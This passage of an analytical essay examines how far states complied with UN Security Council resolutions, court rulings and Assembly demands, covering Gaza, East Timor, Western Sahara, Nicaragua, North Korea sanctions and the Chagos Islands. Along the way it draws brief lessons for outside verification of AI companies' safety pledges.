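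The legal case for the American view that resolution 2728 is non-binding is that the Council did not invoke Chapter VII and used the word "demands" rather than "decides" when it called for a ceasefire. China and Mozambique replied that Council resolutions are binding, and a UN spokesman said that they are international law. This claim is too broad, because the Council can also make recommendations, which are not binding.

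The ceasefire demand was probably binding on Israel, though a competent lawyer could argue otherwise. Under the reasoning of the 1971 Namibia opinion, a Security Council decision can be binding even if it isn't made under Chapter VII, and "demands" is stronger than "calls upon", which the judges accepted as binding in that case. But the Council had expressly recalled Article 25 in the Namibia case, and it did not do so in the ceasefire resolution.

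It made little practical difference. Ramadan ended with the war still going on and Hamas still holding hostages, so neither side had complied. The first long truce came in January 2025, through negotiations that the United States, Egypt and Qatar mediated.

The vote immediately led Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to cancel a delegation's planned trip to Washington in protest at the American abstention. He evidently thought that losing an American veto mattered, even though the Americans described the text as toothless.

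### Resolution 2803: a text the protector wrote

The United States, unusually, drafted the next major resolution on Gaza and wanted both sides to carry it out. Israel and Hamas had stopped most of the fighting in October 2025 under a 20-point plan from President Donald Trump. On 17 November the Council endorsed the plan in resolution 2803, by 13 votes to none with China and Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza*, 2025). The Council welcomed a Board of Peace, which Trump chairs, as a transitional authority and authorised an international force to help secure and demilitarise the territory. According to the Board of Peace (2026), the Council also acknowledged that the parties had accepted the plan and called on them to implement it in full and "without delay".

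The parties had agreed in advance, the most influential outside power was pushing for results, and the Board had to report every six months. Compliance therefore looked much more likely than it had for any of the settlement resolutions.

A year later the results were poor. *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* (Cornwell, 2026) reported that the ceasefire had stopped major fighting but the rest of the plan had effectively stalled. Hamas had not disarmed. *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (Lee and Amiri, 2026), citing the Board's second report, said that Israel had not let the interim Palestinian administration into Gaza and was restricting supplies for shelter and rebuilding. The Gaza health ministry counted 981 Palestinians killed between the start of the ceasefire and 11 June 2026.

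Israeli forces were supposed to withdraw in stages but advanced instead. Israel held 53% of Gaza when the ceasefire began and, by Netanyahu's account, 60% in May 2026. By October it held about 64%, according to Ben Kimon and Halabi's *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (2026). On 1 December the defence minister, Israel Katz, said Israel would keep 70% as a zone without residents until Hamas disarmed, as Xinhua reported in *Israel says to keep control of 70 pct of Gaza* (2026).

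The resolution's wording made this easier to defend. It ties Israel's withdrawal to "standards, milestones and timeframes" for demilitarisation that the parties had yet to agree, and it lets Israeli troops stay on a security perimeter until Gaza is safe from any "resurgent terror threat". China, which abstained, complained after the vote that the text was vague on critical elements. *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, from the Israeli research centre JCFA, calls the framework "legally and operationally ambiguous". Netanyahu says that Hamas is in "blatant violation" and that Israel strikes only to protect itself. Hamas responded to Israel's latest concession by calling for a "genuine ceasefire", according to the Associated Press' *Hamas calls for 'genuine ceasefire' in Gaza* (2026). The Board warned that neither party could treat the other's delay "as license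 for its own inaction", but it could not make either go first.

Months of American pressure have had some effect. AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 Israel agreed to admit a first "pilot" of the international force, with troops from Morocco and Uganda. Israel gave no date for this. The next day the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, publicly urged Israel to let in the interim administration too and told Hamas to disarm as it had agreed.

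This case counts against the idea that a great power's backing is enough to get a resolution carried out. It also casts doubt on the idea that prior consent solves the problem. The parties had consented to a general plan but left the order of the painful steps for later, and the plan stalled over that order.

### What changed anyway

These resolutions have most clearly affected states that the Council was not trying to restrain. Thirteen countries had embassies in Jerusalem in the summer of 1980, and all of them left that year, most after resolution 478 asked them to. Saudi Arabia and Iraq also pressed them to leave by threatening to cut economic ties with countries that stayed. But the practice of keeping embassies out of Jerusalem lasted long after that threat had faded, although Costa Rica and El Salvador returned for about two decades before leaving again. When Trump recognised Jerusalem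 as Israel's capital in December 2017, the other 14 Council members backed a draft resolution objecting, and the United States vetoed it. The American embassy moved to Jerusalem in 2018 and a handful of others followed, but most countries kept theirs in or near Tel Aviv.

The International Court of Justice has also drawn on the resolutions. In July 2024 it advised that Israel must stop all new settlement activity, evacuate its settlers and end its presence in the occupied territory as rapidly as possible. It cited resolutions 465 and 2334 when it explained what other states should do. The opinion is itself advisory, and Israel has not followed it.

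Some governments have begun to act on the call in resolution 2334 to distinguish between Israel and the territories it occupies. In May 2026 the Dutch cabinet approved a decree banning settlement goods from the Dutch market, subject to legal advice, and the Irish government approved a bill to prohibit their import. The European Union sanctioned four settler organisations that month, along with ten members of Hamas's political bureau. The timing suggests that the Gaza war and settler violence prompted these measures more than the resolutions did, though their effects are hard to separate. Settlement goods are a small part of Israel's exports, so even a complete European ban would put far less pressure on Israel than a change in American policy.

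## East Timor and Western Sahara

East Timor can show what happens when a protector withdraws its support. The settlement resolutions can't, because the United States has never withdrawn its protection from Israel for long. Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, about a month after Morocco began taking over Western Sahara. In both cases, a European power was giving up the territory, a movement there wanted independence, and the United States sided with the occupier. But Indonesia left East Timor in 1999, while Morocco still holds most of Western Sahara and the Security Council has moved towards Morocco's terms.

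### Two takeovers, a month apart

Western Sahara is a desert territory on the Atlantic coast, nearly the size of Colorado, which Spain ruled until 1976. Morocco claimed it on historical grounds, while the Polisario Front wanted an independent state there for its people, the Sahrawis. On 16 October 1975 the International Court of Justice advised that it had found no "tie of territorial sovereignty" between the territory and Morocco (Mundy, *Thirty Years of Conflict*), though it accepted that some tribes had owed allegiance to Morocco's sultan. King Hassan II responded by sending some 350,000 unarmed civilians to claim the land, in what Moroccans call the Green March.

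The marchers crossed the border on 6 November. In resolution 380, adopted the same day, the Council deplored the march and called on Morocco to withdraw all the marchers immediately. Three days later Hassan told them to turn back, so Morocco quickly complied with the literal demand. But the demand covered only the marchers, and Moroccan troops had been entering the territory since the end of October. On 14 November Spain agreed to hand over administration of the territory to Morocco and Mauritania. Mauritania gave up its share in 1979, and Morocco took that too. The Council never ordered the Moroccan army to leave, though the General Assembly urged Morocco to end the occupation.

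East Timor, the eastern half of an island north of Australia, was a Portuguese colony. After a short civil war in 1975, a left-leaning independence movement called Fretilin controlled nearly all of it and declared independence on 28 November. Indonesia invaded on 7 December. In resolution 384 of 22 December, the UN Security Council unanimously called on Indonesia to withdraw all its forces without delay. It repeated the call in resolution 389 the following April, with the United States and Japan abstaining. Indonesia annexed the territory in July 1976. Burr and Evans (2001), in *Ford, Kissinger and the Indonesian Invasion, 1975-76*, cite estimates that 60,000 to 100,000 Timorese died in the first year.

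### How the United States shielded both

The United States didn't veto any of these resolutions. It voted for the first one on East Timor, then helped make sure it had no effect. Daniel Moynihan, then the American ambassador to the UN, wrote in his 1978 memoir, *A Dangerous Place*, that the United States had wanted the outcome in both territories and had worked for it. In a passage quoted by Salon (1999), he said the State Department had wanted the UN to prove "utterly ineffective", and that he had pursued this task with "no inconsiderable success". In January 1976 he had cabled Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, to report "considerable progress" in blocking UN action on East Timor, according to a newspaper article excerpted in Global Issues' *The Role of the UN*.

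Ambassadors inflate their own importance in memoirs, so this would be fairly weak evidence by itself. But the declassified records on Indonesia that Burr and Evans collected are more damning.

President Gerald Ford and Kissinger met Indonesia's president, Suharto, in Jakarta on 6 December 1975, the day before the invasion. Suharto asked for understanding if Indonesia had to take "rapid or drastic action". Ford replied, "We will understand and will not press you on the issue." Kissinger asked only that the operation succeed quickly and start after he and Ford had gone home. Indonesia's forces used American equipment, which US law allowed them to use only in self-defence. Kissinger raised this restriction but said that whether it was a problem "depends on how we construe it".

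The administration told Congress that it had suspended new arms sales while it reviewed whether Indonesia had broken the rules, but equipment already on order continued to arrive. During the six-month review, officials also made four new offers of military equipment, including parts for a counterinsurgency aircraft that Indonesia was using in the invasion. Kissinger answered "Illegally and beautifully" when an aide remarked in June 1976 that normal relations had resumed.

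The main motive was the Cold War. Communists had won in Vietnam that spring, and Indonesia was a large, anti-communist oil exporter beside important shipping lanes. East Timor was the twelfth and last item in Kissinger's briefing memo for the Jakarta trip.

The records on Morocco are more mixed, and some suggest that the United States did not approve the invasion. In early October 1975 the CIA's *Moroccan Plans to Invade Spanish Sahara* (1975) warned Kissinger about the plans. The State Department's *Spanish Sahara, 1973–1976* summarises a message in which Kissinger advised Hassan against military action. Later that month Kissinger told Hassan he was concerned about the planned march, and the United States told Spain it would support a Spanish request for a Council meeting, as the State Department's *Telegram 248532 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Morocco* records.

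But Mundy's *Neutrality or complicity?* (2006), also based on declassified files, concludes that the Ford administration adopted an explicitly pro-Moroccan policy during the crisis. Both accounts can be right. The United States armed both Spain and Morocco and didn't want them to fight each other, but it could still have preferred Moroccan rule to a Polisario state backed by Algeria and, as Moynihan saw it, the Soviet Union. According to Atalayar's *Kissinger and Sahara*, Kissinger told Algeria's president that he couldn't "get excited about 40,000 people", referring to the Sahrawis. Still, the case for American complicity in Western Sahara rests more on inference and Moynihan's word than on evidence as plain as the Jakarta transcript.

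Kurt Waldheim, the UN Secretary-General, was working on an alternative plan under which Spain would leave by 1 February 1976, Morocco would abandon the march and the UN would run the territory temporarily. The American diplomat Joseph Sisco described the plan in *Telegram 5445 From the Mission to the United Nations* and called its chances uncertain. Spain made its deal with Morocco instead.

### Indonesia leaves East Timor

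For more than two decades, the demand that Indonesia withdraw appeared to have failed. Britain sold Indonesia military jets, and Australia recognised the annexation. Support for East Timor in the General Assembly shrank until a 1982 resolution passed by only 50 votes to 46, with 50 abstentions, and the Assembly then stopped voting on the issue. But in that resolution the Assembly had also asked the Secretary-General to consult the parties, and Indonesia and Portugal began talks under UN auspices in 1983.

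Western support had weakened somewhat by the 1990s. In 1991 Indonesian troops shot mourners at a cemetery in Dili, the capital, in front of foreign journalists, and the US Congress then cut funding for training Indonesian officers. The executive branch was slower to change. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that the United States was still trying to preserve close ties with Indonesia's military in the months before the 1999 vote.

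The first change came in Indonesia, where the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 wiped out most of the currency's value and left the government dependent on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other lenders. Suharto resigned in May 1998 after three decades in power. His vice-president, B. J. Habibie, took over, and few people expected him to change much, according to *If You Leave Us, We Will Die*. Within eight months his government had offered East Timor a way to leave Indonesia.

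| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 January 1999 | Indonesia says it may let East Timor go if the Timorese reject autonomy |
| 5 May | Indonesia, Portugal and the UN agree on a vote, with Indonesia in charge of security |
| 30 August | On a turnout of about 98%, 78.5% of voters reject autonomy within Indonesia |
| 4 September | The UN announces the result, and militias backed by the Indonesian army step up killing and burning |
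| 8–11 September | The World Bank's president writes to Habibie about the violence, the IMF puts off a mission to Jakarta, and President Bill Clinton cuts military ties and then arms sales |
| 12 September | Habibie agrees to admit an international force |
| 15 September | The Council unanimously authorises the force in resolution 1264 |
| 20 September | Australian-led troops land in Dili |
| Late October | Indonesia's assembly gives up the annexation and the last Indonesian soldiers leave |

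The May agreement left Indonesia in control of security, a weakness that was obvious at the time. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, a speaker named Magno called this a "huge disappointment" for the East Timorese and said the international force should have arrived before the vote. More than a thousand people died in the violence, and most of the population fled. The UN mission, which had promised to stay whatever the result, abandoned all its district offices.

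The dates are good evidence that outside pressure led Habibie to accept a foreign force in September. He had resisted one, then agreed within days of losing American military cooperation and seeing his lenders hesitate. It is much harder to say which pressure changed his mind, because the United States and the lenders acted in the same few days, while a Council delegation was in Jakarta and Australia had troops ready to go. Resolution 1264 gave the force legal authority, but it came three days after Habibie agreed, so it can't have caused his consent. The Council would probably not have approved the force without that consent, because China and Russia were wary of armed intervention against a government's will.

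Withdrawing a powerful backer's support can bring about compliance, but in East Timor the effect was late and limited. Habibie offered the vote while Indonesia still had most of its American support, and losing that support later stopped Indonesia's army from overturning the result.

Resolutions 384 and 389 probably had a small effect too, by helping to keep the annexation from becoming normal. Almost no state besides Australia recognised it, and Portugal remained the legal administering power, which is why it took part in the 1999 negotiations. When the Council set up a UN administration for the territory that October, it cited both resolutions. Indonesia had taken almost 24 years to do what the Council asked, and had done it largely for reasons that had little to do with the Council. East Timor became independent in 2002.

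### Western Sahara's missing referendum

Morocco and the Polisario fought until 1991, when a ceasefire took effect under a UN plan. The Council created a mission, MINURSO, to monitor the truce and prepare a referendum in which the people of Western Sahara would choose between independence and joining Morocco. Both sides had accepted the plan in 1988, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2797 (2025)* (2025).

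Morocco and the Polisario never agreed on who could vote. The Polisario wanted to use Spain's colonial census, while Morocco wanted a wider list that would have favoured integration (ABC News, *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years*, 2026). By early 2000 the UN had found about 86,000 people eligible and had received more than 130,000 appeals. Either side could stall the plan by disputing the list. In East Timor, the UN registered some 450,000 voters in a few weeks because Indonesia did not fight over eligibility.

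The United States was officially neutral in these years. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), President George H. W. Bush told Hassan in 1991 that the dispute was a matter for the UN, and the United States wanted to keep Morocco as an ally without harming American business in Algeria. Morocco lost nothing from this neutrality, since it kept the territory and nobody with influence over it was threatening to take anything away.

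The demand then began to change. In 2003 James Baker, the UN's envoy and a former US secretary of state, proposed several years of autonomy followed by a referendum in which independence would be an option and Moroccan settlers could vote. The Council unanimously gave the plan strong support but did not impose it, and Morocco rejected it. Baker resigned in June 2004. That month the United States designated Morocco a major non-NATO ally and signed a free trade agreement with it.

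In 2007 Morocco offered its own plan, which would let Sahrawis run their internal affairs under Moroccan sovereignty. The Council started calling for a negotiated solution instead of a referendum. According to a Washington Institute report summarised in Assahifa's *Washington Institute Sees Possible Shift in MINURSO Mandate*, by late 2025 the Council's resolutions had not mentioned a referendum for nearly two decades, except in MINURSO's name.

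The ceasefire broke down in November 2020. The next month President Donald Trump recognised Moroccan sovereignty over the whole territory as Morocco agreed to establish relations with Israel. France and the United Kingdom later backed the autonomy plan.

On 31 October 2025 the Security Council adopted resolution 2797, drafted by the United States. Eleven members voted in favour, China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and Algeria did not vote. The Council called on the parties to negotiate without preconditions, "taking as basis Morocco's Autonomy Proposal", and recognised that genuine autonomy "could represent a most feasible outcome". It still asked for a solution that both sides accept and that provides for the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara.

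Resolution 2797 was a large concession to Morocco. The Council had once planned a vote on Morocco's claim, and now it was asking the Sahrawis to negotiate on the basis that the claim was largely right. Morocco's supporters sometimes overstate the concession by saying the Council accepted Moroccan sovereignty. The word "could" in the text is weak, and several members who voted for the resolution said they did not see the matter as settled. Denmark said its vote did not recognise Moroccan sovereignty, and South Korea said the text should not prejudge the talks.

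### What has followed in 2026

The United States pushed hard for an agreement. It brought Morocco, the Polisario, Algeria and Mauritania together in Madrid in early February, the first meeting of all four since 2019, and again in Washington later that month. Morocco reportedly presented a more detailed version of its plan in Madrid, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

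*Washington makes final calculations ahead of UN vote on Western Sahara* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reported that the negotiations had produced little by mid-September. Morocco's foreign minister told the General Assembly that month that autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty was irreversible. Days later Trump's envoy, Massad Boulos, said on French television that three rounds of talks had brought no agreement and that no solution was imminent. *Boulos desmonta el relato de Bourita sobre el Sáhara Occidental* (García, 2026) emphasised the contradiction. García writes for a pro-Sahrawi site, but Boulos works for a government that favours Morocco and had no reason to understate progress.

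MINURSO's mandate was due to expire at the end of October. An American draft resolution would have extended it for a year, made Morocco's plan the only basis for negotiations and renamed the mission MINUSO, dropping the R for "Referendum". A Russian draft would have renewed the mission unchanged. Western Sahara Resource Watch's *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO’s future uncertain* sets out both texts. Russia vetoed the American draft, which had 11 votes in favour, and the Russian draft also failed.

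The mission therefore ended on 1 November. The UN began sending home about 160 military observers and closing around 13 sites (Associated Press, *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires*, 2026). Morocco welcomed the mission's end, while the Polisario called it unacceptable. Morocco said it would keep to the ceasefire (Eljechtimi, *Morocco says it will uphold Western Sahara ceasefire after UN mission ends*, 2026), but the international observers who could check that are leaving. Secretary-General António Guterres said the mission's departure "does not abrogate" the Sahrawis' right to self-determination (allAfrica, *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*, 2026).

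Russia had therefore stopped the United States from completely rewriting the demand but could not restore the old one. Morocco kept the territory, and the monitor it no longer wanted was gone.

Rewriting a commitment makes a compliance record look better without any change in conduct. If Morocco and the Polisario agreed on autonomy, Morocco would comply with resolution 2797 while avoiding the referendum it accepted in 1988. Companies that make AI pledges can do this more easily, since the Seoul text lets each revise its own approach. Anyone checking such a pledge years later should compare the company's conduct with the original wording as well as the current one.

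### Why the outcomes differed

Indonesia's change of leader mattered. Suharto had ordered the invasion and would probably never have offered a vote. Habibie had no such stake in East Timor, and he needed foreign goodwill to rescue the economy.

But Morocco changed leaders too. Hassan died in July 1999, five weeks before the East Timorese voted, and his son Mohammed VI continued his policy on Western Sahara, so a new leader was not enough. The comparison isn't perfect, because Mohammed inherited a stable monarchy that had staked much of its prestige on the territory, while Habibie took over a collapsing regime that was starting to democratise.

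An economic crisis was not enough to end an occupation either. Morocco had a serious debt crisis in the early 1980s and turned to the IMF, but it stayed in Western Sahara while the United States and France armed it against the Polisario. Indonesia's crisis gave outsiders leverage, and in September 1999 they were willing to use it over East Timor.

The strength of the legal claims only partly explains why the two cases turned out differently. The UN treated both places as colonies whose people had a right to choose their future, and the Court had rejected Morocco's claim to sovereignty before the takeover. If law had decided the matter, Morocco would have faced at least as much pressure as Indonesia. Legal standing did make a small difference. Portugal kept its role as administering power and pressed East Timor's case in Europe, whereas Spain declared in 1976 that it had no further responsibility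 for Western Sahara.

How much each occupier valued the territory probably explains more. Indonesia's foreign minister in the 1990s, Ali Alatas, called East Timor a pebble in the shoe. It was a small, poor and costly part of a vast country. Morocco has treated Western Sahara as a national cause for fifty years, settled many of its people there and judged other governments by their position on it. American pressure on the scale of September 1999 might well have failed to move Morocco, or taken years.

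Nobody knows whether Morocco would give way if the United States withdrew its support, because no American government has tried it. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a backer's support can keep a UN demand from being met for decades, and fairly good evidence that withdrawing that support can lead a wavering government to comply. They don't show that the same pressure would work on a government determined to stay.

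## When a permanent member is the one told to comply: Nicaragua, North Korea sanctions and Chagos

A permanent member can veto any demand the Security Council tries to make of it, so demands on it tend to come by another route. Nicaragua won a legally binding judgment against the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the United States defied it. Russia took on an obligation itself by voting for sanctions on North Korea that legally bound every state, and it is accused of breaking them. Mauritius obtained an advisory opinion and a General Assembly resolution against the United Kingdom. Neither was binding, but Britain signed a treaty to do much of what they called for.

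### Nicaragua takes the United States to court

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. In early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours, which damaged ships from several countries. Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April.

The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States accepted it in 1946, in a declaration that required six months' notice to end. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the secretary of state, George Shultz, announced that the declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. The judges ruled that the United States was bound by the notice period. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, and that October it gave notice that it was withdrawing the declaration.

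The Court continued the case without the United States and ruled on 27 June 1986. The judges found by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras, attacking ports and oil installations, and mining the harbours. They ordered it to stop immediately and to pay reparations.

The United States argued that it was helping El Salvador defend itself against rebels whom Nicaragua had been arming. The majority accepted that weapons had reached the rebels through Nicaragua until early 1981, but held that supplying weapons was not an "armed attack", which the right of self-defence requires. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented at great length.

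Unlike the Namibia opinion, the Nicaragua judgment was binding. Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges members to comply with the Court's decisions in their own cases, and lets the winner go to the Security Council if the loser refuses. Nicaragua did so twice, and the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for compliance each time, in July and October 1986. Each draft had 11 votes in favour, with France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstaining. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but that rule doesn't clearly cover the enforcement of judgments, and the Council has rarely applied it. In November the General Assembly called for "full and immediate compliance" by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. It repeated the call in each of the next three years.

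The United States openly did the opposite. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million in mostly military aid for the Contras, and President Ronald Reagan signed it into law that October.

Some of the conduct did stop, though mostly for reasons other than the Court's rulings. The mining had ended before the Court issued its first interim order in May 1984, because the US Senate had voted 84 to 12 against paying for it. In early 1988 Congress refused to renew military aid to the Contras. By then it had learned that officials had secretly funded them with the proceeds of arms sales to Iran, and Central American presidents had agreed on their own peace plan. The judgment gave opponents of the aid another argument, but it is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

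In February 1990 Nicaraguans voted out the Sandinistas and elected Violeta Chamorro, the candidate the United States supported. The Contras disbanded within months. Chamorro's government, which badly needed American aid, dropped the claim in September 1991, before the Court had set the amount of reparations, and the United States never paid.

### Russia votes for sanctions on North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, which banned trade in heavy weapons with North Korea in both directions. More resolutions followed as the tests continued. In 2009 resolution 1874 extended the ban to all North Korean arms exports. In 2017 resolution 2375 restricted new work permits for the labourers North Korea sends abroad to earn foreign currency, and resolution 2397 gave states until December 2019 to send them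 home.

These resolutions were decisions under Chapter VII, so they were clearly binding. Russia voted for all of them and could have vetoed any of them, so it agreed to their specific demands, much as the companies at Seoul agreed to the text of their pledge. This makes the North Korean sanctions a better comparison for AI commitments than the resolutions on settlements or East Timor, which the Council addressed to governments that had never agreed to them.

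For some years Russia carried out at least part of what it had voted for. It told the UN that the number of North Koreans with Russian work permits fell from about 30,000 to about 11,500 during 2018. The United States was already accusing it of letting ships deliver illicit fuel, but Russia still broadly worked within the sanctions system.

Russia's interests changed after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and began using up artillery shells faster than it could make them. North Korea had large stocks that fitted Russian guns. From late 2022, American officials reported deliveries of North Korean ammunition to Russia. Both governments denied trading arms illegally.

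### The expert panel and the veto

The Council had created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to find out who was breaking the sanctions. By 2013 it had eight experts, including one from each of the Council's permanent members. They examined seized cargo, tracked ships, questioned governments and companies, and usually produced two reports a year for the Council's sanctions committee. The panel could not punish anyone or compel anyone to answer, but it named ships, companies and individuals. Banks, insurers and port authorities could use those names to decide whom to refuse.

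The Russian and Chinese experts had a say in what the panel reported. Their influence sometimes weakened its findings, and in 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations. But their involvement also made the published findings harder to dismiss as Western propaganda.

The panel's mandate needed renewing every year. On 28 March 2024, thirteen Council members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed. The Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, argued that the sanctions no longer reflected reality and that the panel had come to serve Western interests. Russia had wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year, but the other members had not agreed.

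This complaint has some merit. The sanctions have no end date, they have hurt ordinary North Koreans, and North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons anyway. But these were reasons to change the sanctions, and they applied equally in March 2023, when Russia voted to renew the panel. By March 2024 the panel was looking into the reported arms shipments to Russia, which is probably the main reason for the veto, though Russia has never said so.

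The panel closed on 30 April 2024. In its last days, its investigators told the sanctions committee that debris from a 2 January strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean Hwasong-11 ballistic missile.

Russia could not end the sanctions in the same way, because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia therefore remains legally bound by rules that no UN panel now monitors. Of all the UN cases, this is the closest to a signatory breaking its own promise and then removing the inspector. In September 2026, Russia and China also blocked the panel on Iran.

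### What the replacement monitors have found

Eleven governments set up their own body, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), in October 2024, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries.

In its first report, in May 2025, the MSMT concluded that both Russia and North Korea were flagrantly violating the resolutions. North Korea had sent at least 100 ballistic missiles to Russia in 2024, and Russian-flagged ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition, according to Dayton Daily News' *US and allies accuse North Korea and Russia of flagrantly violating UN sanctions in military deals*. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia*, a summary published by Malta's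 government, lists air defence systems among the weapons Russia sent to North Korea.

A second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean cyberattacks and IT workers. The third, the MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries, more than six years after the deadline for sending them home. They earned the North Korean government an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most are in China, but Russia had an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 at the end of 2025, some of them building military drones in Tatarstan. That may be as many as Russia had before it started sending them home, although the two counts use different methods. The MSMT also describes a Russian scheme that disguises labourers with student visas.

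This evidence is enough to establish that Russia broke the sanctions, but the exact numbers are uncertain. The top of the range for labourers is nearly three times the bottom. The figures for missiles and ammunition each came from an unnamed team member, so outsiders can't check them. All eleven members are American allies, and most of them arm Ukraine. But the UN's own investigators had already identified a North Korean missile in Kharkiv. The team also told 35 countries in advance what it had found about labourers, and included their replies where they contained new information.

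North Korea rejects the team's authority altogether and has called it a "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). The findings have still had some use. In late October 2026 the eleven governments and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activity and overseas workers (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026), but none of this has made Russia stop.

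Removing the panel therefore deprived the Council of an official and partly neutral source more than it hid the facts. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants outsiders to check AI pledges, but arms shipments are unusually easy to see. They can be traced through satellite images, ships' tracks and serial numbers on wreckage. If a frontier developer skipped a safety test before releasing a model, there might be nothing for an outsider to find.

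### Chagos: from a missed deadline to a signed treaty

The Chagos Archipelago is a chain of more than 60 islands in the middle of the Indian Ocean. Britain governed it together with Mauritius until 1965, when it split the islands off, three years before Mauritius became independent. Britain evicted as many as 2,000 people so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island (ABC News, *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands*, 2026).

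Mauritius could not sue Britain over the Chagos Islands at the International Court of Justice, because Britain's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries. But the General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion without Britain's consent, and in 2017 Mauritius persuaded it to do so. In February 2019 the judges advised, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and must end its administration of the islands "as rapidly as possible". The Assembly then passed resolution 73/295, which gave Britain six months to withdraw unconditionally. Only six states, including Britain and the United States, voted against it.

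| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2019 | The Court gives its advisory opinion |
| 22 May 2019 | The Assembly adopts resolution 73/295 by 116 votes to 6 |
| 22 November 2019 | The deadline passes and Britain stays |
| January 2021 | A maritime tribunal relies on the opinion to treat Mauritius as sovereign |
| November 2022 | Britain's Conservative government announces talks on sovereignty |
| April 2023 | The tribunal draws a sea boundary between Mauritius and the Maldives on that basis |
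| October 2024 | Britain's new Labour government announces a deal in principle |
| 22 May 2025 | Britain and Mauritius sign the treaty |
| January 2026 | President Trump turns against it |
| May 2026 | The bill needed for ratification runs out of time in Parliament |

Britain first pointed out that the opinion was not binding and said it had no doubt about its sovereignty over the Chagos Islands. It repeated its long-standing promise to hand them over once it no longer needed them for defence.

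The maritime tribunal's ruling made that position harder to maintain. Mauritius had asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to settle its boundary with the Maldives. The Maldives objected that nobody could draw the boundary while Britain and Mauritius both claimed the Chagos. The judges replied that the advisory opinion had effectively settled the sovereignty question in Mauritius's favour. Their ruling bound the Maldives but not Britain, which wasn't a party. Still, a non-binding opinion had become part of the reasoning for a binding decision, and British officials had to consider that other courts might rely on it too.

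Keir Starmer's government said it signed because an international court could rule against Britain's claim and put the base at risk, according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands*. This is not conclusive, because a government defending an unpopular deal has an incentive to say that the law left it little choice. British critics of the deal argue that the advisory opinion could safely have been ignored. But a Conservative government had opened the sovereignty talks after two years of losses in international bodies, and it's difficult to think of another reason for it to do so then. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) also credits Mauritius's legal and diplomatic campaign with persuading Britain to negotiate.

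The treaty was also fairly favourable to Britain. It recognises Mauritius as sovereign over the whole archipelago, but Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years and pay Mauritius at least £120 million a year, according to ABC News. The Assembly had asked for an unconditional withdrawal. Even if Britain ratified the treaty now, it would be meeting that demand about seven years late and on negotiated terms.

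### Where the Chagos treaty stands

As of early December 2026, the Chagos treaty is signed but not in force. The Trump administration had welcomed it in 2025, but in January 2026 Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" during a quarrel with European leaders over his wish to take Greenland. In February, Sky Nightly's *US to discuss base with Mauritius as UK returns islands* (2026) reported that the United States still planned to discuss the base with Mauritius, so the reversal did not look final. Britain then angered Trump by restricting the use of its bases for attacks on Iran, and the bill lapsed in May.

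Britain has not said it will bring the bill back. When a Conservative MP asked in writing whether it would, the government replied on 7 September only that it would keep working with both countries, according to UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026). It added that long-term control of the base was "the entire basis" for the agreement. Later that month Trump told the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, that the agreement was a "terrible deal". The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, then said Britain could not go ahead without American support.

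In November Burnham said he wanted to "recast the arrangement", possibly on the model of the American agreement with Denmark over Greenland, but did not explain what that would change. He and Mauritius's prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. Ramgoolam told his parliament on 17 November that sovereignty was not negotiable and that Mauritius was considering every legal option, according to allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026). He also pointed out that the treaty already provides for the Greenland model, a foreign base on another state's territory with that state's consent.

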